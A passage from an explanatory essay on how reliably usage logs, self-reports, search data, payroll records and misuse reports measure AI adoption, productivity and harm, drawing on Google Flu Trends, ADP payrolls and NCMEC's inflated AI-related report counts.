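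The self-reports here were far off. Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI and took 119 minutes with it. A developer who thought AI had saved 20 percent must have believed the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. She might remember the 119 minutes perfectly and still be wrong about how long she would have needed without AI. An AI company's logs don't contain that time either. METR could estimate it only because some tasks in its study were assigned to be done without AI.

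METR's later results were more favourable to AI. In a follow-up published in February 2026, developers who had returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have slowed developers slightly. The follow-up also had a new selection problem, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial understated its benefits.

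METR has since studied Claude's usage data as one of three outside groups in a pilot described in Anthropic's *enabling independent research*. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that METR's early findings suggest newer coding models may save more time than older ones. That seems likely given how much the models have improved, and the 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. But the conversations include no matching tasks done without AI, so any estimate of time saved depends on a guess about how long the work would otherwise have taken.

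The trial is still a good reason to be careful with reported time savings. The scientists in Google's survey said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which is the same kind of estimate that METR's developers got wrong. The scientists may be right, but their answers alone aren't enough to show it.

### A study that could separate the causes

None of the AI studies above compares what people say they did with a complete record of what those same people did. A better study would start with a probability sample of workers and, with their consent, collect their logs from every AI product they use. Researchers could then randomly vary how they ask the questions.

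| Possible cause of a gap | What the researchers would do | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Poor memory | Ask some people the same evening and others a month later | The same-evening answers are closer to the logs |
| Wanting to look good | Tell a random half in advance that they will compare answers with logs | That half admits to handing over more work |
| Different definitions | Have users label their own conversations | Users and the classifier disagree about the same conversation |
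| Missing tools | Add the logs of one product at a time | The gap shrinks with each addition |
| Editing after the chat | Compare the AI's output with the finished work | Users changed much of the text |

Getting people to take part would be difficult. In the Facebook study, only 17 percent of the students contacted completed the first survey, and fewer than half of those agreed to install the tracking software. The logs therefore covered fewer than 9 percent of the students contacted, so selection bias could be large. People may also behave differently when they know researchers are recording them.

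Researchers also need to vary who has access to AI to find out how it affects people's work. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code. After six months, they had started 14 percent more empirical projects than a control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. Researchers who had chosen to adopt coding agents themselves, however, produced more research than those who hadn't. A survey comparing users with non-users could have attributed to AI a difference that existed before anyone used it.

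The trial still relies partly on self-reports. Anyone can check whether a paper has appeared online, but only the researcher knows how many projects she has started, and she might overcount if she has received free software.

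## What did earlier attempts to track society through internet data get wrong?

Nobody yet knows which of today's figures on AI use will turn out to be right. Earlier attempts to turn internet records into statistics are easier to judge because they are older. The best documented is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in November 2008 to estimate flu levels in the United States from people's searches.

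The official figures come from the CDC, which collects weekly reports from doctors on the share of patient visits that involve flu-like symptoms. The CDC took one to two weeks to publish these figures. Google could count searches within about a day, so it offered a nowcast, an estimate of a figure the CDC hadn't yet published.

### How Google chose its search terms

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, started with the 50 million most common search queries in the United States. For each query, they calculated its share of all searches in each week and tested how well that share alone could predict the CDC's figure. They repeated this in nine regions and fitted 450 million models in total. Then they ranked the queries and added the best ones together until adding more stopped improving the fit, which happened at 45. The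 final model was simple:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that used one of the 45 queries, and ε is the error. The logit of P is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), and using it keeps the estimates of P between 0 and 100 percent. The researchers estimated β₀ and β₁ once, so they assumed that a given amount of searching would always indicate the same amount of flu.

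At first it worked well. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures on 42 weeks of data that the researchers had held back for testing.

The weakness was the short official series, which covered only four winters, with 128 usable weeks per region. Anything people search for more in winter rises and falls with flu, even if it has nothing to do with illness. Queries about high school basketball were among the top 100 of the 50 million candidates, and "oscar nominations" ranked 81st. Some queries were also bound to match by luck, but this was a smaller problem. If every query had varied at random from week to week, the best of the 50 million would have had a correlation of less than 0.5 with flu in any one region.

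The model left out those queries, and the 45 it used all looked medical. But searches about bronchitis or cold remedies also rise in winter, and four ordinary flu seasons weren't enough to tell whether they followed the virus or the weather.

### The pandemic it missed

A new flu virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States in the spring of 2009, as winter flu searches were declining. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared Google's estimates with reports from doctors and hospitals. At the national peak that spring, 2.7 percent of visits were for flu-like illness, while Google's estimate was 1.5 percent. An epidemic shows up as illness above the normal level for the time of year, and Google's total for this excess was about one thirty-fourth of the official total. In New York City, flu-like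 illness reached 14.3 percent of emergency-department visits, while Google's estimate for the state peaked at 1.4 percent.

*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and the CDC, found that people had searched less than expected for flu complications such as pneumonia. Those searches had made up 42 percent of the search volume in Google's original model. In September 2009 Google replaced it with a model that used about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the original. The new model closely matched the spring 2009 flu wave nationally, but Google had built it using data from that wave.

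The two studies also show that correlation is a limited measure of a model's accuracy. Cook and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 between the original model's estimates and the CDC's figures for the spring and early summer, after excluding the two weeks with the most news coverage. Olson and colleagues included those weeks, used a period that started about a month later, and found an R² of 0.91, or a correlation of about 0.95. Yet the model had missed the epidemic. Estimates that captured only one thirtieth of every rise and fall would still correlate perfectly with the true figures.

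### Two years of overestimates

The updated model erred in the other direction. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In the first week of 2012, the estimate was about 65 percent above the CDC's figure.

The error was largest the following winter. *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account of the problem by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, reports that the CDC's figure fell from 6.07 to 4.52 percent of visits between the week of December 23, 2012 and the week of January 13, 2013. Over the same period, Google's estimate rose from 7.90 to 10.56 percent. Three weeks after the peak, Google's estimate was more than twice the official figure and showed the epidemic still growing.

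Google's flu estimates were less accurate than simply assuming that nothing had changed since the CDC's last report. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, tested that rule by using the previous week's CDC figure as the estimate for the current week. Google's typical error was 2.2 times as large as the rule's from March 2009 to July 2015, and 4.5 times as large in the 2012–13 season. The test slightly favors the rule because the CDC's figures often took longer than a week to arrive, but even figures three weeks old predicted current flu better than Google's estimates did.

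### Why the estimates stayed too high

Copeland and colleagues at Google blamed the error on heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 flu season, which they concluded had led worried people to search for flu when they weren't ill. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned of this possibility in 2009. Google had software to remove sudden spikes in searches, but had designed it for surges of three to seven days, and this one lasted all season.

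News coverage probably did make the January 2013 error worse, but it can't be the whole explanation. Lazer and colleagues point out that the large errors began a year earlier. They also doubt that coverage in 2012–13 exceeded that of bird flu in 2005–06 or swine flu in 2009, when the updated model performed fairly well. Google presented its chart of news coverage and errors as starting in 2004, but the news data seem to begin only in 2010, so the chart leaves out both panics.

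The model was also out of date. Google hadn't refitted it since 2009 because it had performed well in the following seasons. Copeland and colleagues found that refitting the same model on data up to 2012 would have cut the worst estimate from 10.56 to 8.21 percent, removing about 39 percent of the error. Elastic net, a method that gives each query its own weight and shrinks the weights of less useful queries, brought the estimate down to 5.82 percent and removed 78 percent of the error. Google tried these alternatives after it knew how the season had gone, so they might not have done as well at the time. Still, the searches contained more information about flu than the old model extracted.

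Lazer and colleagues suspect that Google's changes to its search engine were partly responsible for the model's overestimates of flu. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Someone who would once have made a single search about flu might now also click on a suggested search about treatments, and the model would count the second search as a sign of more illness. The long run of overestimates began in August 2011, which fits this explanation but is only circumstantial evidence. Google could have tested the idea by hiding the suggestions from a random group of users, but outsiders couldn't.

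Outsiders couldn't check which queries the model used because Google never published the list. Google had reason to keep it secret. Copeland and colleagues report that when *The New York Times* printed one of the queries at the service's launch in 2008, searches for it increased immediately. Secrecy didn't cause the overestimates, but it made them harder to diagnose. Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's results for earlier years actually contained the 2008 model's results, and they could confirm this only by finding an old copy of the website in the Internet Archive. Google could at least have published the queries it had stopped using.

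In the autumn of 2013 Google introduced an updated model that reduced the influence of news-driven searches. The model's estimates were too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and its estimated peak was about 30 percent above the CDC's. In 2015 Google announced that it was ending the service.

### How ARGO repaired the method

Yang and colleagues kept the searches but stopped treating them as a substitute for official data. Their model, ARGO, combines both:

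current flu level = μ + Σ αⱼ × (CDC figure from j weeks ago) + Σ βᵢ × (frequency of search term i) + error

Every week ARGO re-estimates all the weights using only the previous two years of data, so the weights on search terms change when people change how they search. ARGO also penalizes large weights, which reduces many of them to exactly zero. In an average week, it used 14 of the 100 candidate terms.

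The table shows each method's typical error divided by the error from repeating last week's CDC figure. A number below 1 means the method's error was smaller.

| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2011–12 season | 2012–13 season | 2014–15 season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 3.02 | 4.45 | 0.70 |
| Last three CDC figures | 0.96 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 0.93 |
| Last three CDC figures plus Google Flu Trends | 0.91 | 1.38 | 1.28 | 0.91 |
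| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

ARGO was more accurate than the simple rule in every season. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the searches, because ARGO also used official figures from six months and a year earlier, and the method based on the last three CDC figures didn't. But searches seem most useful when flu activity changes suddenly. ARGO underestimated the start of the 2009 pandemic, when past seasons suggested that flu should be falling, and corrected the error the next week by giving more weight to searches. It missed the peak of the 2012–13 season by one week, compared with about four weeks for Google Flu Trends.

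ARGO can correct itself only while the CDC keeps publishing. It makes the official figures available sooner, in effect, but it couldn't replace them.

### Twitter and the Pirate Party

Researchers have also tried to predict elections from social media. In 2010 Andranik Tumasjan and colleagues reported that German parties' shares of mentions on Twitter before the 2009 federal election had come close to their shares of the vote. They had counted only the parties already in parliament. Andreas Jungherr and two colleagues later repeated the count and included the Pirate Party, a small party that campaigned on internet freedom. It had the most mentions but won only 2 percent of the vote.

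People can tweet about a party without voting for it, and Twitter users aren't a representative sample of voters. Pirate Party supporters were overrepresented on Twitter, roughly as programmers are among Claude users. Tumasjan and colleagues also analyzed the tweets after the election, when they knew which parties had mattered. A forecaster would have had to choose the parties and dates in advance, and the predicted winner depended on those choices.

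Campaigns can also manipulate Twitter data by posting in large numbers to make a candidate seem popular. The employees who sent extra AI queries to meet a monthly target inflated usage data in much the same way.

### Payroll records and the official jobs figures

The payroll company ADP estimates employment from payroll records rather than from what people search for or talk about. It processes pay for about 26 million US workers, roughly a fifth of the private-sector workforce, and publishes a monthly estimate of private employment shortly before the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) releases the official figure. The estimate was once a forecast of the official number, but ADP Research describes the version relaunched in 2022 as an independent measure.

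Pew Research Center's *How ADP employment data compares with official BLS jobs reports* (2025) found an R² of 0.98 between the two series since 2010. But this compares total jobs, which grew by more than 25 million in both series, and any two series that rise steadily will be highly correlated. Economists mostly watch the monthly change, where the two agree much less. In Pew's data for January to August 2025, the two monthly changes differed by an average of 44,000 jobs, while the official figure grew by an average of only 74,000 a month.

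The differences largely cancelled out, though. Over those eight months ADP's total rose by 584,000 jobs and the official total by 590,000.

This makes ADP a poor guide to any one month. For November 2026 it reported a gain of 76,000 private jobs (Reuters, *US private payroll gains below expectations in November, October data revised lower*, 2026). Two days later the official report showed a gain of 6,000 (Econbrowser, *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators*, 2026). The official figure may also change. In 2025 the average revision between the first and third estimates was 53,000 jobs, so a gap of 70,000 doesn't prove that ADP was wrong.

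ADP has sometimes been closer to the truth than the first official report. In July 2025, ADP reported a loss of 33,000 jobs for June, and a day later the BLS reported a gain of 147,000 (investingLive, *Next week's ADP report might be the most important of the year*, 2025). The BLS number included government jobs, which ADP leaves out, but that wasn't the main reason for the gap. In the revised data that Pew collected, private employment fell in June by 27,000 according to the BLS and by 23,000 according to ADP.

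Both series avoid long-term drift because ADP and the BLS regularly correct them against employers' unemployment-tax filings, which cover more than 95 percent of jobs. Google could also have corrected its model against official figures, but from 2009 to 2013 it didn't. The tax data arrive months late, so both job series can still be wrong in the meantime. In April 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, private employment fell by 19.6 million in the official series and by only 6.1 million in ADP's. The gap was smaller in the three months to November 2025, when ADP's series averaged a loss of about 4,000 jobs a month and the BLS's a gain of about 52,000 (Economic Policy Institute, 2026).

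### Where AI logs resemble flu searches

Google presumably counted flu searches accurately in January 2013, but its mistake was using them to estimate how many patients were visiting doctors. OpenAI doesn't need a similar step to report how many messages people send to ChatGPT, because it counts the messages themselves. Internet data have also worked well in other cases where they measured their subject directly. For example, prices from online shops showed that Argentina's official inflation figures were too low.

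For counts of AI use, ADP is a better comparison than Google Flu Trends because ADP sees only its own clients' payrolls, just as OpenAI sees only its own users' messages. If a million people switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, OpenAI's count would fall even though total AI use had not.

Logs become a proxy when researchers use them to predict job losses. The logs identify tasks, not users' jobs, and even if AI saves a bookkeeper time, her employer might cut her hours, give her other work or take on more clients. The links between tasks and jobs, and between time saved and job losses, can change, as the link between searches and illness did.

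The risk of overfitting is also greater than it was for flu. OpenAI's public series covers 27 months, while O*NET has more than 900 occupations. If an analyst compared employment with 900 random 27-month usage series, the best match would typically have a correlation of about 0.6, positive or negative, by chance. Steady growth would cause the same trouble that winter caused for Google, because AI use has risen so consistently that it will correlate with almost anything else that has been rising or falling since 2024, such as the average age of the workforce.

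Yin and Ogut partly avoid this problem by comparing occupations with one another, so a change that affects every occupation equally doesn't affect the comparison. But uneven changes still can. For example, higher interest rates may have hurt software companies especially badly, and software is also where people use Claude most.

Changes to AI products affect these two uses of the logs differently. If a company halves its price and its customers send twice as many messages, the logs correctly show that use of its product has doubled, but that is no reason to think the number of jobs at risk has doubled too. Major launches have public dates, so an analyst can look for a break in the series. Smaller changes are harder to spot. For example, a chatbot that starts ending its answers with an offer to do more will probably get more messages, much as Google's suggestions may have produced more searches.

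News coverage can distort estimates of harm in particular. After a report about voice-cloning scams, many people might ask a chatbot whether a call they received was genuine. A classifier that detects conversations about fraud would flag more of them, even though the extra conversations came from people trying to avoid fraud.

AI companies have been more open about their methods than Google was. OpenAI's researchers published most of the instructions for their classifiers, which carries little risk for ordinary uses because few people have a reason to disguise a request for a recipe. Google's argument for secrecy is stronger for misuse than it was for flu, because publishing a fraud classifier's exact criteria would help fraudsters avoid detection.

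Researchers could use ARGO's solution for employment, since the BLS publishes new figures every month and they could keep correcting their models against them. It would be much harder to use for fraud, because nobody publishes a weekly count of frauds committed with AI. People could detect Google's errors by comparing its estimates with the figures the CDC published each week. A model that estimated AI fraud from chat logs could be wrong for years before anyone noticed.

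## Can anyone count how often AI is misused?

AI companies publish reports on the misuse they catch. Cyber agencies, regulators and child-protection groups count attacks, breaches and illegal images, usually without knowing what part AI played.

### What company threat reports contain

Threat reports consist mostly of case studies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance, scams and biological misuse. Anthropic said these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Choosing cases this way is sensible for warning other companies about new tactics, but it can't show how common misuse is.

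Patterns among the cases are also hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that only one case involved Anthropic's Fable- or Mythos-class models. The safeguards on those models may have deterred criminals, or fewer people may have used the models, or their misuse may have been harder to detect.

Companies publish some totals, but rarely with a denominator. OpenAI (2025) said it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. A network could be a handful of accounts or thousands, and nobody knows how many OpenAI missed. In June 2026 Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year or so. It called them "just a subset" of its bans, chosen because there was enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques.

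Anthropic concluded that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. That may well be true, but the way the cases were selected favours this conclusion, because someone who used Claude throughout a break-in would leave far more detail than someone Anthropic banned after two questions.

Google also publishes threat research. In November 2025 ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, summarized a Google paper that found existing AI hacking tools were fairly unsuccessful and still at the testing stage. This finding is about how well the tools worked, not how many people were trying them.

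The misuse a company finds also depends on tips from others. OpenAI began investigating a scam operation in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Without a tip, many requests from people misusing AI look harmless. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence operation whose accounts used ChatGPT partly to extract usernames and format data for worksheets, tasks that many office workers do every day.

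Criminals may also split their work among several companies' models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out. Two companies could then each count the same operation, or neither might see enough to recognize it.

### Why detections can rise when misuse doesn't

The number of cases a company reports depends on three things:

detections = true misuse × share detected + false alarms

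Suppose 10,000 accounts a month try to use a chatbot for fraud, and the company catches 5 percent of them, or 500. If it improves its detection and catches 10 percent the next month, the count doubles to 1,000 even though the same number of accounts attempted fraud. Even if that number fell by a fifth, to 8,000, the company would catch 800 and report a 60 percent increase.

A wider definition has the same effect. In 2025 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, received 323 percent more reports of child sex trafficking than in 2024 and 158 percent more reports of online enticement. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes part of the increase to the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that requires companies to report both crimes. NCMEC thinks the new figures reflect the true scale of trafficking better than the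 old ones did, but even if that is right, the 323 percent increase is a bad measure of how much trafficking grew.

Detections can also fall while misuse continues. Suppose a company bans 1,000 hackers and 600 of them move to open-weight models. The company would see 1,000 fewer hackers, but only 400 would have stopped. Stein and colleagues note that cloud providers still process usage data for the open-weight models they host, but hackers can avoid this by running the models on their own machines.

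Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that attackers are using "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorized access to commercial models. Use through a reseller does reach the model company's servers, but the company may see dozens of customers as one account.

### Attacks and breaches in official counts

The NCSC doesn't sell AI, and it hears from victims as well as from AI companies. On November 24, 2026, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Three weeks earlier, AI was helping to uncover a surge of software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

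Both statements could be true. Attackers may have started using AI for break-ins they would previously have carried out by hand, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise much faster than attacks in general. Or the increase may have become clear only in November. The NCSC's announcement gave no figures, so it is hard to tell which.

The NCSC can recognize many of these attacks because the software behind them is "noisy", meaning it makes many detectable attempts. The agency warns that future tools may be stealthier. Investigators could then attribute fewer attacks to AI even as AI becomes more useful to attackers.

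A summary of recent data leaks by Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, shows that reports of leaks through unauthorized access rose from 166 in April 2026 to 303 in September. The Commission then received 830 in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with 10 a day in September.

An increase that large is unlikely to be a coincidence of timing, but there can be more reports than attacks. According to the Commission's notes, when one firm handles data for another, both may report the same event. A single break-in at a contractor with 40 clients could therefore produce 41 reports. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by Nippon.com staff, adds that attacks on cloud providers increasingly affect several companies at once. Some of October's increase may have come from a few such attacks.

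Other features of the count make it too low. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that the true scale could be larger because the count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, which report through other authorities. The figures are also preliminary. In 197 of the 830 October reports, the number of people affected was still unknown.

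Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) reports a much smaller increase, with 193 cyber incidents at Japanese companies in all of October, up 138 percent from September. The Commission received more than four times as many reports in half the month. If the smaller count treats an attack on a shared provider as one incident, that could explain much of the difference.

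Neither count shows how many of the attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools, and the Commission's table has no column for AI use. Companies must file a first report within three to five days of discovering a breach, when they may not yet know how the attacker got in. It would probably be better to ask about AI in the fuller report they submit later.

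### How one company's scans became an "AI flood"

The non-profit NCMEC's count of reports involving generative AI is the best example of how misuse figures can go wrong. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the number of these reports to its CyberTipline rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

Most of the 2025 increase came from Amazon, which was checking images from the public web before using them to train its models. NCMEC divides that year's reports as follows:

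| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's checks of training data | 1.1 million |
| Other companies' training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
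| Other exploitation, such as through chat | More than 3,000 |
| AI's role unclear | More than 133,000 |

Only about one report in eight definitely concerned something a user had done with AI. Amazon says its scans produced 1,098,047 reports, which is about 77 percent of the increase from 2024 to 2025 if its AI division contributed nothing to the 2024 total. The division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and if NCMEC counted all of them as AI-related, Amazon's share of the increase would be about 74 percent.

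Almost none of those reports were correct. After human review, Amazon confirmed 4,376 as child sexual abuse material and retracted the other 1,093,671. Its software compared each file with a database of known abuse images, and Amazon had set it to flag even doubtful matches. This was reasonable for cleaning training data, since wrongly discarding a holiday photo does little harm. But Amazon scanned billions of files, and the classifier-error formula shows that when real cases are so rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false reports than correct ones. With two billion files, a rate of about 0.05 percent would produce all the retracted reports.

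The public didn't learn any of this for months. In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that companies had filed 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet". In September NCMEC (2025) announced that AI-related reports had risen from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025, without explaining Amazon's part in the increase. A press release for a US Senate bill cited the newspaper's article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading alarmingly fast.

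In January 2026, a Bloomberg investigation revealed the source of the reports. The head of the CyberTipline told Bloomberg that Amazon's volume was "really an outlier" (reprinted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, 2026). Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. *The New York Times* had corrected its article after a day to say that the total also included attempts to create such material, but Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the correction still didn't describe what Amazon had found.

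Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, traces the confusion to a single checkbox, labelled "Generative AI", on the standard form companies use to report to NCMEC. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, she explains that a company might tick it because a user made an abusive image, because someone asked for one and the model refused, or because the company found an old photograph in its training data. NCMEC replied that it was working on a more detailed form but that companies decide what to put in it. Amazon hadn't included the files or anything that would identify them, and NCMEC had learned about the false positives only a week earlier.

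### Telemetry at one remove

NCMEC publishes the total number of CyberTipline reports, but nearly all of the data comes from companies. In 2025, companies submitted 21.18 million reports, compared with 170,193 from the public. Just over 300 companies reported anything, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters of all reports. A change in one company's software can therefore look like a change in crime. NCMEC also isn't fully independent of the companies, since Amazon has a seat on its board and gives it millions of dollars in cloud-computing credits.

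NCMEC can correct some errors because its staff look at the files. Between 2023 and 2025 they identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had labelled only about 11,000. So the companies' labels missed most of the AI-generated files, and Amazon's reports inflated the AI total with files that weren't AI-generated. These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different figures and both change from year to year.

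Even without Amazon's reports, more than 400,000 AI-related reports remain for 2025. That is about six times the 2024 total, or eleven times if 30,759 of the 2024 reports came from Amazon. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) reports that Childlight, a child-safety research institute, calculated an increase of more than 8,400 percent since 2023. Misuse surely grew, but how much is unclear. According to EconoTimes, NCMEC couldn't determine AI's role in more than 200,000 of the remaining 2025 reports, and companies may have become more willing to label reports as AI-related.

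The big AI companies also differ in what they disclose. OpenAI filed 75,027 child exploitation reports in the first half of 2025, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. Google publishes its number of reports but not the share that involve AI, so nobody can compare the two companies' figures.

Trained analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse material, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, only 14 percent more than in 2024 (IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026)). By contrast, NCMEC's AI-related reports rose more than twentyfold over the same period.

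The mix of videos and images changed much more than the 14 percent figure suggests. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* reports that AI-generated videos rose from 13 to 3,440. Together these figures imply that the number of AI-generated images fell by about a third. But the IWF found more images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

The IWF also counts all the abuse images it records, so the AI-generated share can be calculated. *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 4,586 of the 449,298 images the IWF recorded in 2025, or about 1 percent, were AI-generated. This is a share of what its analysts found, not of everything that exists. It may also be too low, because the analysts used to recognize many AI images by their polished look and found in 2025 that this no longer worked, so the measured share could fall as image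 generators improve.

NCMEC's next annual figure will need similar care. Amazon says it improved its scanning in 2026 to reduce false positives substantially. AI-related reports could therefore drop by a million, and some journalists will presumably mistake that for a decline in misuse.

Other organizations' reports can also contain company data. Anthropic contributed some results from its 832 banned accounts to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. Citing Verizon and Anthropic as two sources for the same finding would count Anthropic's records twice.

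### Incident databases and the press

Incident databases collect reports of harm from many companies' products. Volunteers and editors add cases to the AI Incident Database, mostly from news articles, and group articles about the same event. The OECD's monitor finds and groups news articles automatically. Grouping avoids counting an event again for each article about it, but it can't add events that no newspaper covered.

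The share of cases that journalists cover also changes as a problem becomes familiar. The first company to lose money to a cloned voice makes international news, but later cases may not even be reported locally. Suppose journalists cover one in ten of the first 100 cases and one in 1,000 of the next 10,000. A database built from news reports would record ten cases in each period, although misuse had grown a hundredfold. When a topic becomes fashionable, coverage can instead grow faster than misuse.

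The databases are more useful for finding out what kinds of harm occur. Stein and colleagues note that researchers have already used them to build classifications of AI harms. They suggest that governments also collect AI incidents from industry regulators, create an ombudsman to whom citizens can report harm, and require companies to report major incidents. These measures would bring in cases that never reach the press, but the number of reports would still depend on who knew about the measures and used them.

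### What a usable rate would need

A common definition would have prevented much of the confusion over Amazon. Childlight recommends separate categories for wholly synthetic images, altered images of identifiable children, and mixtures of the two. A form would also need to distinguish between what a user made, what a user asked for, and what a company found in its training data. For fraud or hacking, companies would have to agree on whether to count attempts or successes, and whether five accounts run by one gang are one case or five.

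The right denominator for a misuse rate depends on the question. A company could report confirmed cases per million active accounts, so that a growing product wouldn't look more dangerous just because it had more users. But the police couldn't use that rate to work out what share of all frauds involve AI.

The hardest part is estimating what the company missed, which requires outsiders to check conversations that its classifiers didn't flag. Suppose a company has 100 million conversations and flags 10,000 as fraud. Auditors check a random sample of the flagged ones and find that 80 percent are real, which gives about 8,000 cases. They then read 10,000 random unflagged conversations and find no fraud. From that, they could be 95 percent confident only that the rate among unflagged conversations was below about 0.03 percent, which allows for up to about 30,000 missed cases. The true total could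 be anywhere from about 8,000 to 38,000.

Auditors could narrow this range without reading millions of chats. They could sample more heavily from conversations that the classifier scored as slightly suspicious, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. They would still miss fraudsters whose requests look like ordinary office work, because they would be relying on what the chats show.

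Investigators can avoid some of these problems by starting with the victims. Japan's regulator could have specialists examine a random 300 of its 2,094 breach reports for signs of AI use. The sampling error would be no more than about 6 percentage points. Suppose the specialists found AI in 20 percent of the cases, ruled it out in 50 percent, and couldn't tell in the remaining 30 percent. AI's share of the sampled breaches would be between 20 and 50 percent. That range is wide, but the estimate would cover attacks that used open-weight models, which no AI company could count.

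## Do public records show harms that usage logs miss?

AI can also harm people without anyone intending it. A graduate may never get a first job because an employer now gives the work to a chatbot, or a user's delusions may grow over weeks of conversation. If the graduate has never used AI, no AI company has a record of her. Payrolls, tax registers and death certificates do include people who never used AI, though they rarely mention AI.

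### Young workers in payroll records

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow employment by age and occupation since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They included only firms that used ADP throughout the period, so that a new client's existing workers wouldn't be counted as new jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which reports monthly updates of the study, describes a sample of 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022.

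Each worker gets the exposure score of their occupation. The main scores come from a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, which used ratings by people and a language model of whether language models could at least halve the time each task takes. The economists rank more than 730 occupations by score, divide them into five groups, and count the workers of each age in each group every month.

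They also use Anthropic's estimates, based on Claude logs, of how much of each occupation's Claude use is automation (handing over tasks) and how much is augmentation (working with Claude). Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations with a higher share of automation, while augmentation showed no clear pattern. The logs show how people use AI, which ratings of what AI could do can't show. But the logs cover only people who chose Claude, and the payroll records don't show whether a worker's employer uses AI at all.

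In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their August revision, the economists put the gap for young workers at 19 percent in June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups since November 2022 and had grown by about 10 percent in the other three:

gap = 1 − (0.89 / 1.10) ≈ 19 percent

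Nearly half of the 19 percent gap exists because employment grew in less exposed occupations, so 19 percent isn't the share of young workers who lost their jobs. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. The first version of the paper became known for a figure of 13 percent, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that figure after removing changes that affected a whole firm, so it can't be compared directly with the 19 percent.

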